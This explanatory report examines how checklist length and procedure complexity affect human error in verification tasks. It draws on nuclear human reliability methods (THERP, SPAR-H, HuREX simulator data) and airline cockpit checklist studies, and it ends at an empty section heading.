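# How checklist length and procedure complexity affect human error in verification tasks

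## What verification is, and how length and complexity enter it

Verification means comparing a piece of work, a setting or a proposed action with what it should be, then deciding whether to pass or reject it. A nurse verifies a dose before giving it, a pilot verifies the position of the wing flaps before take-off, and a programmer verifies a command before letting an AI coding agent run it. Organisations add these checks because skilled people occasionally make errors. Checkers make errors too, and how many they make depends partly on the design of the check, including how many items it has and how much work each item takes.

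Most practical advice favours short checks. Shortform's *PDF Summary* of *The Checklist Manifesto*, a popular book by the surgeon Atul Gawande, gives five to nine items as the typical length. In *Implementation of checklists in health care; learning from high-reliability organisations*, all the experts interviewed called a limit on length crucial, and one warned about colleagues, often inexperienced ones, who keep asking for additions. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* is less definite, advising that the right length depends heavily on the task and that designers should consider a break after ten items or fewer. This may well be good advice in many settings, but it leaves open what happens to the errors that a deleted item would have caught.

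### Checking as distinct from doing

In its standards, the US Department of Energy (DOE) defines independent verification as checking that an operation conforms to set criteria, and as checking a component's position separately from the activities that put it there (DOE, 1996). A second person can also verify a calculation, not only a component such as a valve or switch (DOE, 1993).

A grocery delivery shows how a check can go wrong. A supermarket worker packs twelve items, and the customer verifies the work by comparing the bags with the order. A miss occurs when an error is present and the checker passes it, as when the customer accepts salted butter although the order said unsalted. A false alarm is the rejection of a correct item, such as sending back the right milk because the dairy has changed its label. An omission is a skipped step or checklist item, such as when the customer accidentally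 skips the line for yeast.

Skipping a checklist item (an omission) only sometimes causes the checker to miss an error. If a customer checking a bag of groceries against a list skips the line for yeast, and the yeast is in the bag, the omission does no harm and goes unnoticed. A customer can also read every line and still fail to notice that the butter is missing. A fully ticked list is therefore weak evidence that the checker caught the errors, and weaker still if the checker approved items without examining them (rubber-stamping).

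Misses and false alarms trade against each other, and psychologists describe the trade with signal detection theory. It splits a checker's performance into sensitivity, which is how well the checker can tell wrong items from right ones, and criterion, which is how much evidence the checker needs before rejecting anything. Let H be the share of wrong items that the checker rejects, F the share of correct items that the checker rejects, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

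sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A checker who rejects 84% of wrong items and 16% of correct ones has z-values of about 1 and −1, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0. Suppose the checker becomes more reluctant to reject items, and now rejects 50% of wrong ones and 2.3% of correct ones. The z-values are then 0 and −2. Sensitivity is still 2, so the checker can tell wrong items from correct ones as well as before, but the criterion has moved to 1 and the miss rate has risen from 16% to 50%.

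### Two ways of using a checklist

One way to use a checklist is to read an item, do it, and go on to the next. The other is to do the work from memory, then stop and go down the list to confirm each item. Gawande calls these Read-Do and Do-Confirm, according to Shortform's summary. Degani and Wiener (1990) use the terms "call-do-response" and "challenge-verification-response" in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA based on observing 42 airline crews and interviewing pilots. Hales and Pronovost (2006), in *The checklist*, likewise distinguish guiding the user from checking the task after it is complete.

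Using a checklist counts as verification only when it confirms work already done. Reading each item and then doing it is a way of carrying out the work, which is verified only if somebody looks at the result afterwards. *Career Pilot*, a column from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), explains that a pilot who uses the list to do the work has one opportunity to catch an error, while a pilot who sets up the cockpit first and then runs the list has two. If the pilot skips a given switch once in a hundred set-ups and skips its checklist line once in a hundred readings, and the two lapses are independent, both happen once in ten thousand flights. In practice the lapses are probably related, since the same tired person makes both, and the real figure would then be higher.

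Reading each step and then doing it is still appropriate for some procedures. According to PRISM's *Cockpit Checklist Fundementals* (2023), a brief for aircraft operators, the US Federal Aviation Administration tells its inspectors not to accept do-then-verify for emergency procedures without substantial evidence that it works. This is presumably because few crews perform those procedures often enough to rely on memory.

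Length can also turn a checklist from a way to verify completed steps into a list of steps to perform. Degani and Wiener found that when the routine checklist was long, pilots tended to flip the switches as they read them out, to get through it faster. They still completed the checklist, but they no longer checked each switch a second time.

### Length, complexity and small errors that add up

Length is the number of items or steps in a check. Procedure complexity is everything else the steps demand, such as branches, calculations, cross-references and judgement. A list of thirty yes-or-no questions is long but simple, whereas a check with one item is complex if that item requires a unit conversion. If a grocery order says two pounds of potatoes and the bag says 900 grams, the customer has to know that two pounds is 907 grams and then decide whether the seven-gram difference matters.

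The effect of length on omissions has a simple formula. Let p be the chance that the checker skips any one step, and n the number of steps. The chance of getting through all of them without a skip is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so

chance of at least one omission = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance p of omitting any one step is 1%, and omissions are independent, the chance of at least one omission is 9.6% with ten steps, 26% with thirty and 45% with sixty. The 1% is invented for illustration, but engineers have published estimates of such rates for nuclear control rooms.

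Complexity affects risk through p, the probability of failure at each step. The same formula works for any kind of failure at a step, including a wrong calculation. The number of items alone is a poor guide to risk. Thirty simple items with a failure rate of 0.1% each give a 3% chance of at least one failure. One unit conversion that people get wrong 5% of the time is riskier than all thirty together. On a sixty-step list, halving p from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance of at least one failure to 26%, the same as keeping p at 1% and removing half the steps.

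The formula assumes that steps fail independently, but they often don't. A phone call in the middle of a check can cause someone to miss items 12 to 15 together. When omissions cluster like this, the formula overstates the chance of at least one omission, because the same number of omissions is concentrated in fewer runs. In the extreme case, where the checker either completes the whole list or skips all of it, the chance of an omission is p regardless of the list's length. The formula also holds p fixed as n grows. If people pay less attention to each item on a long list, p rises with n, and the chance of an omission over sixty steps could be well above 45%.

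### Coverage against attention

An error can get past a check either because nobody was assigned to look for it or because somebody looked and missed it. The first kind of failure depends on coverage, the share of possible errors that the check requires someone to look for. Shortening a checklist may reduce misses among the remaining items, but it may also reduce coverage.

Degani and Wiener report that people who write cockpit checklists disagree about how much to include. Some argue that if the purpose is to verify that the aircraft is correctly set up, every setting belongs on the list. Others argue that pilots may do a very long list badly or skip it altogether. Yet if a short list omits a setting, an error in that setting will go unnoticed. Degani and Wiener add that legal departments, when involved, always want the doubtful item included. Hospital handovers present a similar problem.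 *The Preservation of Cued Recall in the Acute Mentally Fatigued State* warns that when a handover contains a large volume of information, some of it will probably be lost, while a minimal handover may leave out something crucial.

The share of errors a check catches is C × (1 − m), where C is the share of errors the checklist covers and m is the share of covered errors the checker misses. Suppose 100 errors a year reach a check whose 40 items cover all of them, but the length tires the checker, who finds only 60%. The manager cuts the list to 20 items, and the checker now finds 90% of the errors it covers. The shorter list still covers most errors if they concern a few well-known items that the manager keeps, but it covers only half if errors are spread evenly over all 40 items.

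| | 40 items | 20 items, errors concentrated | 20 items, errors spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors covered | 100 | 90 | 50 |
| Share of covered errors found | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 60 | 81 | 45 |
| Passed because nobody had to look | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Passed because the checker missed them | 40 | 9 | 5 |

With the same cut and the same gain in attention, the checker catches 21 more errors in the first workplace and 15 fewer in the second. For the checker to catch at least as many errors as before, the shorter list must keep at least two thirds of the coverage, which is the old detection rate divided by the new one (60/90). If the checker had already been finding 95% of errors, even perfect attention afterwards would not make up for losing more than 5% of coverage.

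Researchers who measured only the items left on the list would find that detection rose from 60% to 90% in both workplaces, and would count the second as a success. Judging a cut also requires counting the errors that got through on the dropped items. If one of those errors can kill somebody, a designer would do better to weight each error by its harm than to count them all equally.

Reducing complexity need not involve this trade-off. If the supermarket prints the order in grams, the customer checks the same potatoes with less arithmetic and no loss of coverage. However, someone at the supermarket now does the conversion once, and an error there would reach every customer.

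### Why long or complex checks might fail

The rise in detection from 60% to 90% with a shorter list is an assumption in the table. Whether shortening a list has a similar effect in practice depends on the checker's mental processes, and the evidence on the proposed mechanisms is uneven.

Working memory is the small store in which people hold the information they are using at the moment. On a paper list without tick boxes, the checker has to keep their place in working memory. Degani and Wiener, drawing on the psychologist Donald Broadbent, compare that place to a pointer that any other activity easily displaces. A longer list leaves more time for an interruption, and a checker who loses their place can reasonably start again only if the list is fairly short. A complex item places a different demand on working memory, since the checker has to remember a half-finished sum or a condition from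 the previous page. Degani and Wiener base this account on observation, interviews and incident reports. It is plausible, but they did not compare error rates on lists of different lengths, so the size of the effect is unknown from their work.

Habituation is the gradual loss of attention to something that recurs without consequence. Nearly all the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said the checklist often became an automatic routine, a "sing-song" they answered from memory. Many had at some time looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it in the right one, because it was usually there.

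In closely related experiments on searching images for targets, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that searchers became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, with the criterion shifting by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1). Sensitivity did not change significantly.

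That reluctance can be reasonable. If the checker from the signal detection example reviews 1,000 items of which ten are wrong, the lenient criterion catches five of the errors with 23 false alarms, and the strict one catches about eight with 158. A long list with very few errors seems likely to make people reluctant in the same way, though searching a picture is different from reading a list. The size of the shift is also somewhat uncertain. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons, and the smaller studies tended to report larger shifts. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, feedback that few working checkers get.

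A longer checklist increases time pressure if the time allowed stays the same. In a three-minute check, 18 items get ten seconds each, and 36 items get five. Degani and Wiener cite laboratory work in which faster responses go with more errors, and infer that a pilot who scans a panel in a hurry will see it less accurately. Caruso and colleagues expected short time limits to make the rare-target shift worse but found no significant effect, possibly because experiments with tight deadlines also tend to use easier displays. More time doesn't guarantee attention either. In *The checklist checkup & checklist fatigue* (2024), Bharat Datt, a perfusionist (the person who runs the heart-lung machine during surgery), admits that he sometimes fails to pay proper attention to the checklist, especially when he has time.

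## Error rates per step in nuclear control rooms

The last section used an invented 1% chance of skipping a step. Nuclear engineers need a better figure because, when they assess a plant's safety, they estimate how often operators will fail as well as pumps and valves. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), trace this work to the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratories studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. The basic quantity in human reliability analysis is the human error probability, the number of times an error occurs divided by the number of opportunities for it. If operators skip three steps in every thousand, the probability of an omission is 0.003 per step.

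### How THERP builds an estimate

The best-known method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann (1980) described it in a draft of the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, and the final edition followed in 1983.

Bell and Swain (1983), in *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, explain how to apply it. The analyst visits the plant, goes through the procedure with the people who use it, and splits the work into small tasks. For each task, the analyst lists the likely errors, such as forgetting the step, choosing the wrong switch or misreading a gauge. The analyst then puts these errors into an event tree, a diagram that forks at each possible error into success and failure. Each fork gets a probability from the handbook, which the analyst adjusts for conditions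 such as stress or poor labelling and for the chance that someone might notice the error in time. Multiplying the success probabilities along the tree gives the chance of a faultless run, as in the compounding formula from the last section but with a different p at each step.

Deciding what counts as a step takes some judgement. In Bell and Swain's main example, operators respond to a small leak of reactor coolant, and one instruction requires them to partly close four valves whose switches sit side by side. Bell and Swain count this as a single opportunity for omission, because the operator will remember all four or forget all four. When an operator later has to close four switches in a badly laid out ventilation room, they again count one opportunity for omission, but four opportunities to pick the wrong switch. A list of 40 lines may therefore contain far fewer than 40 opportunities for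 omission if people handle the lines in groups.

### Omissions on short and long lists

The 1983 handbook has separate omission rates for lists of up to ten items and for longer lists, and for lists with and without a place to check off each item. The values usually quoted from it, per item, are:

| | Up to 10 items | More than 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| With check-off, used correctly | 0.001 | 0.003 |
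| Without check-off, or with check-off used wrongly | 0.003 | 0.01 |

Suppose an operator works through 8 items with check-off. The chance of at least one omission is 1 − 0.999^8, or 0.8%. A 30-item list with check-off has the higher rate of 0.003 per item, and the chance is 1 − 0.997^30, or 8.6%, nearly eleven times as high. The same sum for each combination of rate and length gives:

| Omission rate per item | 8 items | 30 items |
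|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| 0.003 | 2.4% | 8.6% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 26% |

At the short-list rate, 30 items would give a risk of 3.0%, so the extra items alone multiply the risk by 3.7. The higher rate per item multiplies it by another 2.9. The first factor follows from the number of items if omissions are independent, but the second depends on the empirical claim that people skip any given item more often when the list is long. If that claim is wrong, the risk for the 30-item list is about a third of the estimate.

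Check-off matters about as much as the length band in these figures. Adding it to a 30-item list cuts the chance of an omission from 26% to 8.6% without shortening the list.

Taken literally, the values also imply that adding an eleventh item to a ten-item list with check-off raises the chance of an omission from 1.0% to 3.3%. Presumably the real rate rises gradually, if it rises at all, and the two bands are a convenience for the analyst. Splitting a 30-item list into three lists of ten therefore would not necessarily reduce the risk to 3.0%. It might if the crew stopped between lists, but three lists read back to back may well carry the same risk as one long list.

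The comparison also doesn't justify cutting a checklist from 30 items to 8, since somebody may still have to do the other 22. The handbook's omission rate for people who should be using a written procedure but aren't is usually quoted as 0.05 per item. If operators did the 22 tasks from memory at that rate, the chance of leaving out at least one would be 68%. The cut reduces omissions only if those tasks were unnecessary or something other than memory ensures they get done.

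### How much of this is judgement

Bell and Swain say that most of the handbook's values are extrapolated from tasks outside nuclear plants that call for similar behaviour, and they complain of a "dearth of actuarial data". The four omission rates take only three values (0.001, 0.003 and 0.01), spaced about a factor of three apart, which also suggests that experts ranked the situations rather than measuring error rates.

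Each value is a median with an error factor. Dividing the median by the factor gives the 5th percentile of the expected rates, and multiplying gives the 95th. The factor usually quoted for these omission rates is 3, so the rate for a long list with check-off runs from 0.001 to 0.009, and the risk of skipping at least one of 30 items runs from 3% to 24%. The low end of that range is no higher than the median rate for a short list. Bell and Swain describe the ranges as "based on subjective judgment".

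The values also assume normal operation, experienced and licensed staff, an average level of administrative control and no unusual stress, so an analyst studying an emergency has to adjust them. In the abstract of their draft, Swain and Guttmann describe the values only as adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and practices within a plant, and for rough comparisons among plants. Comparing a short list with a long one fits that use, but the ratio between the two error rates is as much a matter of judgement as the rates themselves.

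The NRC lists four other ways to get these error rates: structured expert judgement, records from training simulators, performance modelling, and reports of errors in working plants. Simulator records are the most useful here because analysts can count both the errors and the opportunities for error.

### What Korean crews did in simulators

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute collects records of operator errors in a project called HuREX (Human Reliability Data Extraction). Licensed crews train on full copies of their own control rooms, and experts review the recordings and count errors for 22 types of task. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports results from 165 training sessions between 2017 and 2019 in digital control rooms, where crews practised responding to equipment faults, coolant leaks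 and power failures. For tasks in which a supervisor plans and directs the response, the paper uses data from older analog rooms instead.

| Task | Opportunities | Skipped | Done wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the state of an indicator | 9,572 | 0 | 19 (0.2%) |
| Comparing a reading with a limit | 6,930 | 0 | 1 (0.01%) |
| Operating a simple control, such as closing a valve | 2,762 | 34 (1.2%) | 3 (0.1%) |
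| Setting a control to a given value | 87 | 4 (4.6%) | 0 |
| Adjusting controls as the plant responds | 556 | 20 (3.6%) | 9 (1.6%) |
| Telling an operator to use a control (analog rooms) | 830 | 40 (4.8%) | 13 (1.6%) |

Crews skipped 1.2% of simple control actions, slightly more than the highest of the four handbook rates. The difference is not surprising, since the handbook assumes normal operation and these crews were dealing with faults and accidents. At 1.2% per action, a crew would have about a 30% chance of skipping at least one action in 30.

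Omissions were much rarer in reading and checking. The analysts counted none in 22,792 opportunities across all eight types of information-gathering task. Even allowing for chance, that puts the rate below about one in 7,600, far under the handbook's lowest value. Crews may skip readings much less often than actions, but a missed reading may also be harder to spot on a recording than an untouched switch. HuREX also separates deviations that might affect safety from those that would not, so the count may leave out some harmless omissions.

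The 0.2% error rate for indicators counts every indicator the crew looked at in its denominator, including those that showed what the crew expected. It is therefore not a miss rate, and the share of abnormal indicators that crews misread could be much higher.

Park and colleagues report errors by type of task, not by length of procedure. Their tables therefore test the general level of the handbook's rates but not its most relevant claim, that people skip each item about three times as often on a long list as on a short one.

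### Complexity inside the step

The same data are more informative about complexity. Crews made errors on 5.2% of the tasks that required adjusting controls as the plant responded, counting both kinds of error. A crew would have to read about 27 indicators to have the same chance of making an error, given the error rate for indicator readings.

The Korean institute's researchers have also developed a complexity score for written procedures called TACOM, short for task complexity. It combines how much information the operator must handle, the number of actions, how the actions branch and depend on one another, how much plant knowledge they require, and how much the operator must decide without explicit criteria. Because the number of actions is one component, a high score can reflect a procedure's length as well as its complexity. A finding that errors rise with TACOM would not by itself show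 which component is responsible.

SPAR-H, a simpler method that the NRC course also teaches, adjusts a base error probability for complexity. According to the worksheets in Kelly and Boring's course, the analyst starts with 0.001 for an action or 0.01 for a diagnosis, then doubles it for a moderately complex task or multiplies it by five for a highly complex one. A poor procedure also multiplies the probability by five. For an action, having barely enough time multiplies it by ten. The number of steps is not one of the method's eight factors, partly because the analyst rates the task as a whole.

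Park and colleagues' second dataset comes from SHEEP, an Idaho National Laboratory programme in which 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students each ran a simplified simulator alone. Of the two simulators, Rancor is very simple, and the Compact Nuclear Simulator has more complicated systems, screens and procedures.

Overall error rates were no higher on the Compact Nuclear Simulator than on Rancor, which is simpler. Students made errors on about 0.9% of tasks on both, while operators made errors on 0.65% of tasks on Rancor and 0.30% on the Compact Nuclear Simulator. Operators may have done better on the Compact Nuclear Simulator because it felt more like their own plants, but the mix of tasks also differed.

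Most of the errors on Rancor occurred in two kinds of task, setting a control to a value and adjusting controls as the plant responds. These tasks made up 7% of the operators' opportunities for error but accounted for 32 of their 54 errors (59%). Among the students, they made up 7% of opportunities and 58% of errors. Shortening such a procedure by deleting readings and simple switches would make it look much easier but leave most of the errors in place. Redesigning the two error-prone kinds of task would prevent more errors and would not require dropping a check.

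### Second people and dependence

The handbook also gives values, again based largely on judgement, for how often a person checking someone else's work misses an error. As usually quoted, a checker on a routine task misses 10% of errors with written materials and 20% without them. The figure falls to 1% when the check requires active work, such as taking a special measurement. It rises to 50% when one member of a two-person team reads out the procedure and checks the other's actions as they happen.

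Multiplying the worker's error rate by the checker's assumes that the two fail independently. They often don't. A misleading label can fool both people, and a checker who trusts a colleague may look less carefully. Reliability analysts call this dependence, and THERP sorts it into five levels. Kelly and Boring's worksheets give a formula for each, where P is the chance that the second person would fail if working independently:

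- zero dependence: P
- low: (1 + 19P)/20
- moderate: (1 + 6P)/7
- high: (1 + P)/2
- complete: 1

Suppose a checker reviews the 30-item list with check-off, and would miss 10% of omissions if working independently. Without a checker, the chance of at least one omission is 8.6%. With one, the chance that at least one omission gets past both people depends heavily on the level of dependence:

| Dependence | Checker misses | At least one omission gets past both |
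|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 0.9% |
| Low | 14.5% | 1.3% |
| Moderate | 23% | 2.0% |
| High | 55% | 4.8% |
| Complete | 100% | 8.6% |

A checker doing the same work removes about nine tenths of the risk at zero dependence but less than half at high dependence. The SPAR-H worksheets count two failures by the same crew, close together in time and place, as completely dependent, while a different crew working at another time gets low dependence. In a chain of checkers, they also count the third error in a row as at least moderately dependent on the one before, and the fourth as at least highly dependent, so an analyst cannot bring the estimated risk close to zero by adding more checkers.

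### How often people caught errors

The NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to find out how self-checking, peer-checking and automation affect errors in digital control rooms. Park and colleagues had a year, so they reanalysed the HuREX and SHEEP data instead of running a new experiment. They define self-checking as operators correcting their own errors, and peer-checking as other crew members alerting operators to their errors.

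In the Korean digital control rooms, crews made 251 errors and corrected 65 of them, about a quarter. This includes corrections of either kind. The result varied with the type of work:

| Type of work | Errors | Corrected | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reporting information | 27 | 15 | 44% |
| Interpreting the situation | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Planning and directing the response | 146 | 40 | 73% |
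| Carrying out actions | 77 | 10 | 87% |

These figures are much worse than the 10% or 20% usually quoted for a checker, though the comparison is rough. The handbook's checker is assigned to check, whereas these crews noticed errors while running a simulated emergency. A second person in the room evidently does not catch errors as reliably as someone assigned to check.

Digital control rooms seem to help crews correct some errors but not others. Crews left 44% of information errors uncorrected in digital rooms, compared with 65% in analog rooms, and Park and colleagues credit the large shared displays and personal workstations. But crews left 87% of action errors uncorrected in digital rooms, compared with 55% in analog rooms, and Park and colleagues suspect this is due to the extra work of moving between screens. The analog figures are based on only 17 information errors and 20 action errors,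 so neither difference is very reliable.

SHEEP measured how often people working alone corrected their own errors. On Rancor, operators corrected 12 of 52 errors and students 6 of 68. On the Compact Nuclear Simulator, which is more complicated, operators corrected 3 of 27 and students none of 82. People did not make more errors overall on the more complicated simulator, but they were less likely to notice the ones they made.

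All three corrections on the Compact Nuclear Simulator came when the procedure led the operator back to the same task or to a related system. Park and colleagues suggest that recovery there depended more on this repetition than on expertise. Three cases are very few, but they are relevant to procedure length because an editor shortening a procedure would probably start by cutting steps that appear twice.

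Peer-checking is harder to assess because Park and colleagues did not test crews both with and without it. They infer its value by comparing operators working alone on a simplified simulator, the Compact Nuclear Simulator, with crews on a full one. The lone operators left 92% of information errors uncorrected, compared with 44% for crews. For action errors, the figures were 89% and 87%. It seems plausible that colleagues help a good deal with misread information and very little with wrong actions. But the lone operators made only 12 information errors and 9 action errors, and the simulators and scenarios also differed, so the effect of peer-checking still needs a direct test.

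### Fewer steps, more errors

Park and colleagues compared three ways of starting up the Rancor reactor, with 15 operators and 15 students in each. In the first, participants set a target and an automatic function moved the control rods. In the second, they moved the rods themselves, which takes more steps. In the third, they controlled feedwater flow by hand.

Logistic regression estimates how a condition changes the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. In this analysis, errors were about 2.7 times as likely on automated tasks as on manual ones for operators and students combined, and 4.1 times as likely for students alone. For operators alone, they were 1.7 times as likely, but this result was not statistically significant. The other two results were significant only at the 90% level, a lenient threshold, and the underlying correlations were very weak (0.07 for both groups combined and 0.09 for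 students).

They based their explanation on watching the participants. During start-up, someone has to keep the core temperature below 399°C or the reactor shuts down. When the automatic function moved the rods, many of the students stopped monitoring the temperature. The shorter, automated procedure removed steps that had kept people attending to the reactor.

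## Airline checklists in routine flight and in an emergency

Airline crews run normal checklists on every flight, mostly to confirm that they have already set the controls correctly. Emergency checklists guide the response to a failure such as an engine fire, and pilots rarely need them outside a simulator. Pilots who run a long normal checklist several times a day may stop paying attention to it, and pilots in an emergency may not have time to finish a long one.

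### Fifty items or thirteen

Degani and Wiener observed crews from the cockpit on 72 flights, about 140 hours of flying, at one US airline that flew short and medium routes. They did not tell the crews exactly what they were observing. They also interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines and read accident and incident reports. They did not analyze the reports statistically, because most accident reports describe the outcome and not the checklist error behind it, and because pilots choose which incidents to report. Their study is therefore better evidence of how checklist errors happen than of how often they happen.

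Checklists designed to cover every setting are very different from those that cover only the critical ones. One airline's DC-9 checklist had 81 items for engine start, taxi and take-off. Boeing's 757 checklist included only steps whose omission would directly harm normal operation, and left out anything that the aircraft's computer would warn the crew about. Some airlines that flew the 757 kept those items anyway. Between engine start and take-off, one airline's 757 checklist had 50 items and another's had 13.

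Degani and Wiener compared the two airlines' very different checklists for the same aircraft, but not the crews' errors, which a designer would also want to compare. Even if they had counted errors, a lower count couldn't be credited to the shorter list alone, because the airlines probably also differed in training, routes and management. Degani and Wiener add that an airline would find it difficult to measure whether a minimal checklist works in daily operation, and even harder to defend one after an accident.

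A 13-item list also relies more on the computer. Critics of that reliance cited two US accidents, Northwest flight 255 in 1987 and Delta flight 1141 in 1988. Both crews tried to take off without extending the flaps, the wing surfaces that add lift at low speed, and the warning system failed in both aircraft. But the checklists did not prevent the accidents either. The Northwest captain never called for the taxi checklist. The Delta crew read out the flaps item and gave the correct response even though the flaps were still retracted.

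Pilots seem to tolerate longer checklists when they run them less often. Short-haul pilots run the checklists three to ten times a day, and Degani and Wiener warn that a long list may lead some to check only what they consider critical. Long-haul pilots, who run the lists once or twice a day, objected less to length in the interviews. Some may see the list as their last chance to catch a mistake before crossing an ocean.

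Crews may also skip a checklist because it is very short. Of six crews that Degani watched on the 757, two ignored the in-flight checklists for a whole flight and left the card in its slot. Degani and Wiener suspect that pilots were tempted to memorise the list because it had so few items. Two crews are very weak evidence, though, and both were on a short last flight of the day, after a long one.

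Checklists can also grow for reasons that have little to do with the risk of error. One airline's 757s twice landed with flight attendants standing in the aisle. The attendants' cue to prepare the cabin was the no-smoking sign, which came on automatically when the pilots lowered the landing gear. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) inspector then required pilots to switch the sign on by hand and added this step to the before-landing checklist, which gave them one more task at a busy moment. Degani and Wiener say that such a checklist becomes a "dumping site" for problems that managers want to show they have settled, and that pilots then take the whole list less seriously.

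### Grouping and order

Degani and Wiener do not set a maximum checklist length. Some of the older aircraft they reviewed had before-start checklists with as many as 76 items for the first flight of the day, which they call "somewhat absurd". They advise dividing a long list by system, such as hydraulics or electrics, and leaving space between the groups on the card. People can hold only about seven items in working memory, but related items can count as one, so groups should make it easier to keep one's place. Grouping keeps every item on the list, but if Bell and Swain are right that people remember or forget related controls together, a pilot who loses their place may skip a whole group.

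They recommend ordering items to follow the layout of the cockpit panels, so that the pilot's eyes and hands move steadily in one direction. Items should also come at a time when the pilot can complete them. One crew in Denver postponed the fuel item because nobody had fuelled the aircraft yet, and realised ten minutes after take-off that it had never been fuelled. According to an estimate in the incident report, the fuel was not yet on board at that point in about three quarters of the airline's Denver departures. Moving the item to a later checklist would have prevented most of those postponements without changing the number of items.

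Degani and Wiener recommend putting critical items near the beginning of a checklist, because the chance of an interruption rises as the crew works down the list. On Delta flight 1141, the flaps item was in the short last part of the taxi checklist, which the crew ran after a delayed engine start. The crew thought they were fourth in line for take-off, but within 15 seconds of starting that engine they received clearance to taxi onto the runway, and they hurried through the remaining items. The first officer responded to the flaps item in less than a second.

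Turner and Huntley (1991), in *The Use and Design of Flightcrew Checklists and Manuals*, a study for the FAA, recommend instead that critical items such as flaps be the last ones checked before take-off and landing. This is presumably because a late check leaves less time for a setting to change. Degani and Wiener address that problem by having the crew repeat one or two critical items. For example, the crew checks the flaps early and again before take-off, in case a change of runway requires a different setting. Degani and Wiener warn against repeating many items, since that may weaken the crew's performance on the whole list.

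Neither pair of researchers tested the two orders against each other. But if the argument about interruptions is right, moving the flaps item from the end of the list to the beginning protects it from interruptions at least as well as deleting every item before it.

### What an observer saw on 60 flights

Twenty years later, Dismukes and Berman (2010) supplied some of the missing counts in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*. Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights from the cockpit at three airlines and recorded every departure from written procedure that he could see, however minor. The two researchers call these deviations rather than errors because some were sensible in the circumstances. Berman recorded 899 deviations: 391 in monitoring the aircraft, 314 in flying it and setting up its systems, and 194 in using checklists.

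Crews averaged about three checklist deviations per flight. At one airline, the ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and a pilot could get each of them wrong in several ways, so Dismukes and Berman estimated that the deviation rate per opportunity was probably well under 1%. Berman saw two or fewer checklist deviations on 31 flights and between three and 13 on the other 29. Crews with more checklist deviations before take-off also tended to have more afterwards (a correlation of 0.54), so some of the variation seems to come from the crews, regardless of checklist length.

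The checklist deviations fell into six types. Dismukes and Berman did not study the effect of checklist length, so the last column of the table below is an inference from their descriptions.

| Deviation | Count | Likely effect of a shorter list |
|---|---|---|
| Setting controls while reading the list, instead of setting them first and then checking | 48 | Perhaps fewer cases, but more left undone in each |
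| Answering without looking, or answering that a wrong setting was right | 43 | Little |
| Omitting an item, or doing it wrongly or incompletely | 42 | Fewer omissions, unless the designer merges items |
| Starting the list at a bad time | 31 | Some help, since a short list is easier to fit in |
| Running the list from memory | 17 | Possibly more cases |
| Not calling for the list | 13 | Little or none |

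Pilots or others corrected only 28 of the 194 checklist errors. In ten of those 28, one pilot forgot to call for a checklist and the other suggested it. Crews corrected a larger share of wrongly set systems and controls, 32 of 62, but that is still only about half of the errors of a kind that checklists exist to catch.

In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no effect that the researchers could see, apart from weakening a safeguard. The counts have limits, because only one observer could go on each flight, so nobody could check his judgement, and some deviations are much easier to see than others.

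### Which deviations a shorter list would prevent

A shorter list most clearly reduces omissions, since there are fewer items to skip. But the 42 cases also include incomplete answers, wrong wording and failures to announce that the list was complete. Some pilots postponed an item and then forgot it, and others lost their place after an interruption, but in many cases Berman saw no interruption.

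Merging two checklist lines into one shortens the card without reducing the amount of checking, and probably makes it easier to miss half of it. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes a line that read "hydraulics", with the response "set and checked". The response covered pump switches on the overhead panel and pressure gauges on the front panel, but some pilots looked only at the switches. Dismukes and Berman recommend using as few combined items as possible and specifying a response for each part, which could make the list longer.

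The case for shortening checklists to prevent the most common deviation, in which pilots set the controls while reading the list, is mixed. Degani and Wiener linked this habit to long lists. But Berman and Dismukes point out that many people struggle to check something carefully twice in quick succession, and that would be true of a short list too. They suggest that airlines cut excessive repetition between the set-up and the checklist, and tell pilots plainly which items need a second check.

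If pilots keep skipping the set-up and going straight to the checklist, removing repeated items from the checklist means they leave more steps undone. At one airline, the set-up before arrival included turning on the seat-belt sign, checking the cabin pressure system and scanning the flight instruments for signs of failure. The checklist repeated the first two but not the scan, so a pilot who skipped the set-up never did the scan. Dismukes and Berman report that most crews went straight to this checklist.

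Checklist length has less to do with errors of timing. One captain called for the taxi checklist as the aircraft approached a runway intersection, so the first officer was looking down when both pilots needed to be looking outside. A shorter list would have let the first officer look up sooner, but waiting until after the intersection would have avoided the problem entirely. In another case, a first officer forgot to call for a checklist at 18,000 feet and remembered several minutes later at 10,000 feet, which could happen with a list of any length.

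In the same study, checklist deviations were spread across the phases of flight roughly in proportion to the number of checklist items in each phase. Taken at face value, this suggests that halving the items would halve the deviations. It gives no sign that pilots do worse on each item when there are more of them, as the nuclear handbook assumes they would, but it is only a rough test of that assumption. A phase with many items may have several short checklists instead of one long one, and pilots are busier in some phases than in others. The counts also don't show how many errors would go uncaught on items that a designer removed.

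### Answering without looking

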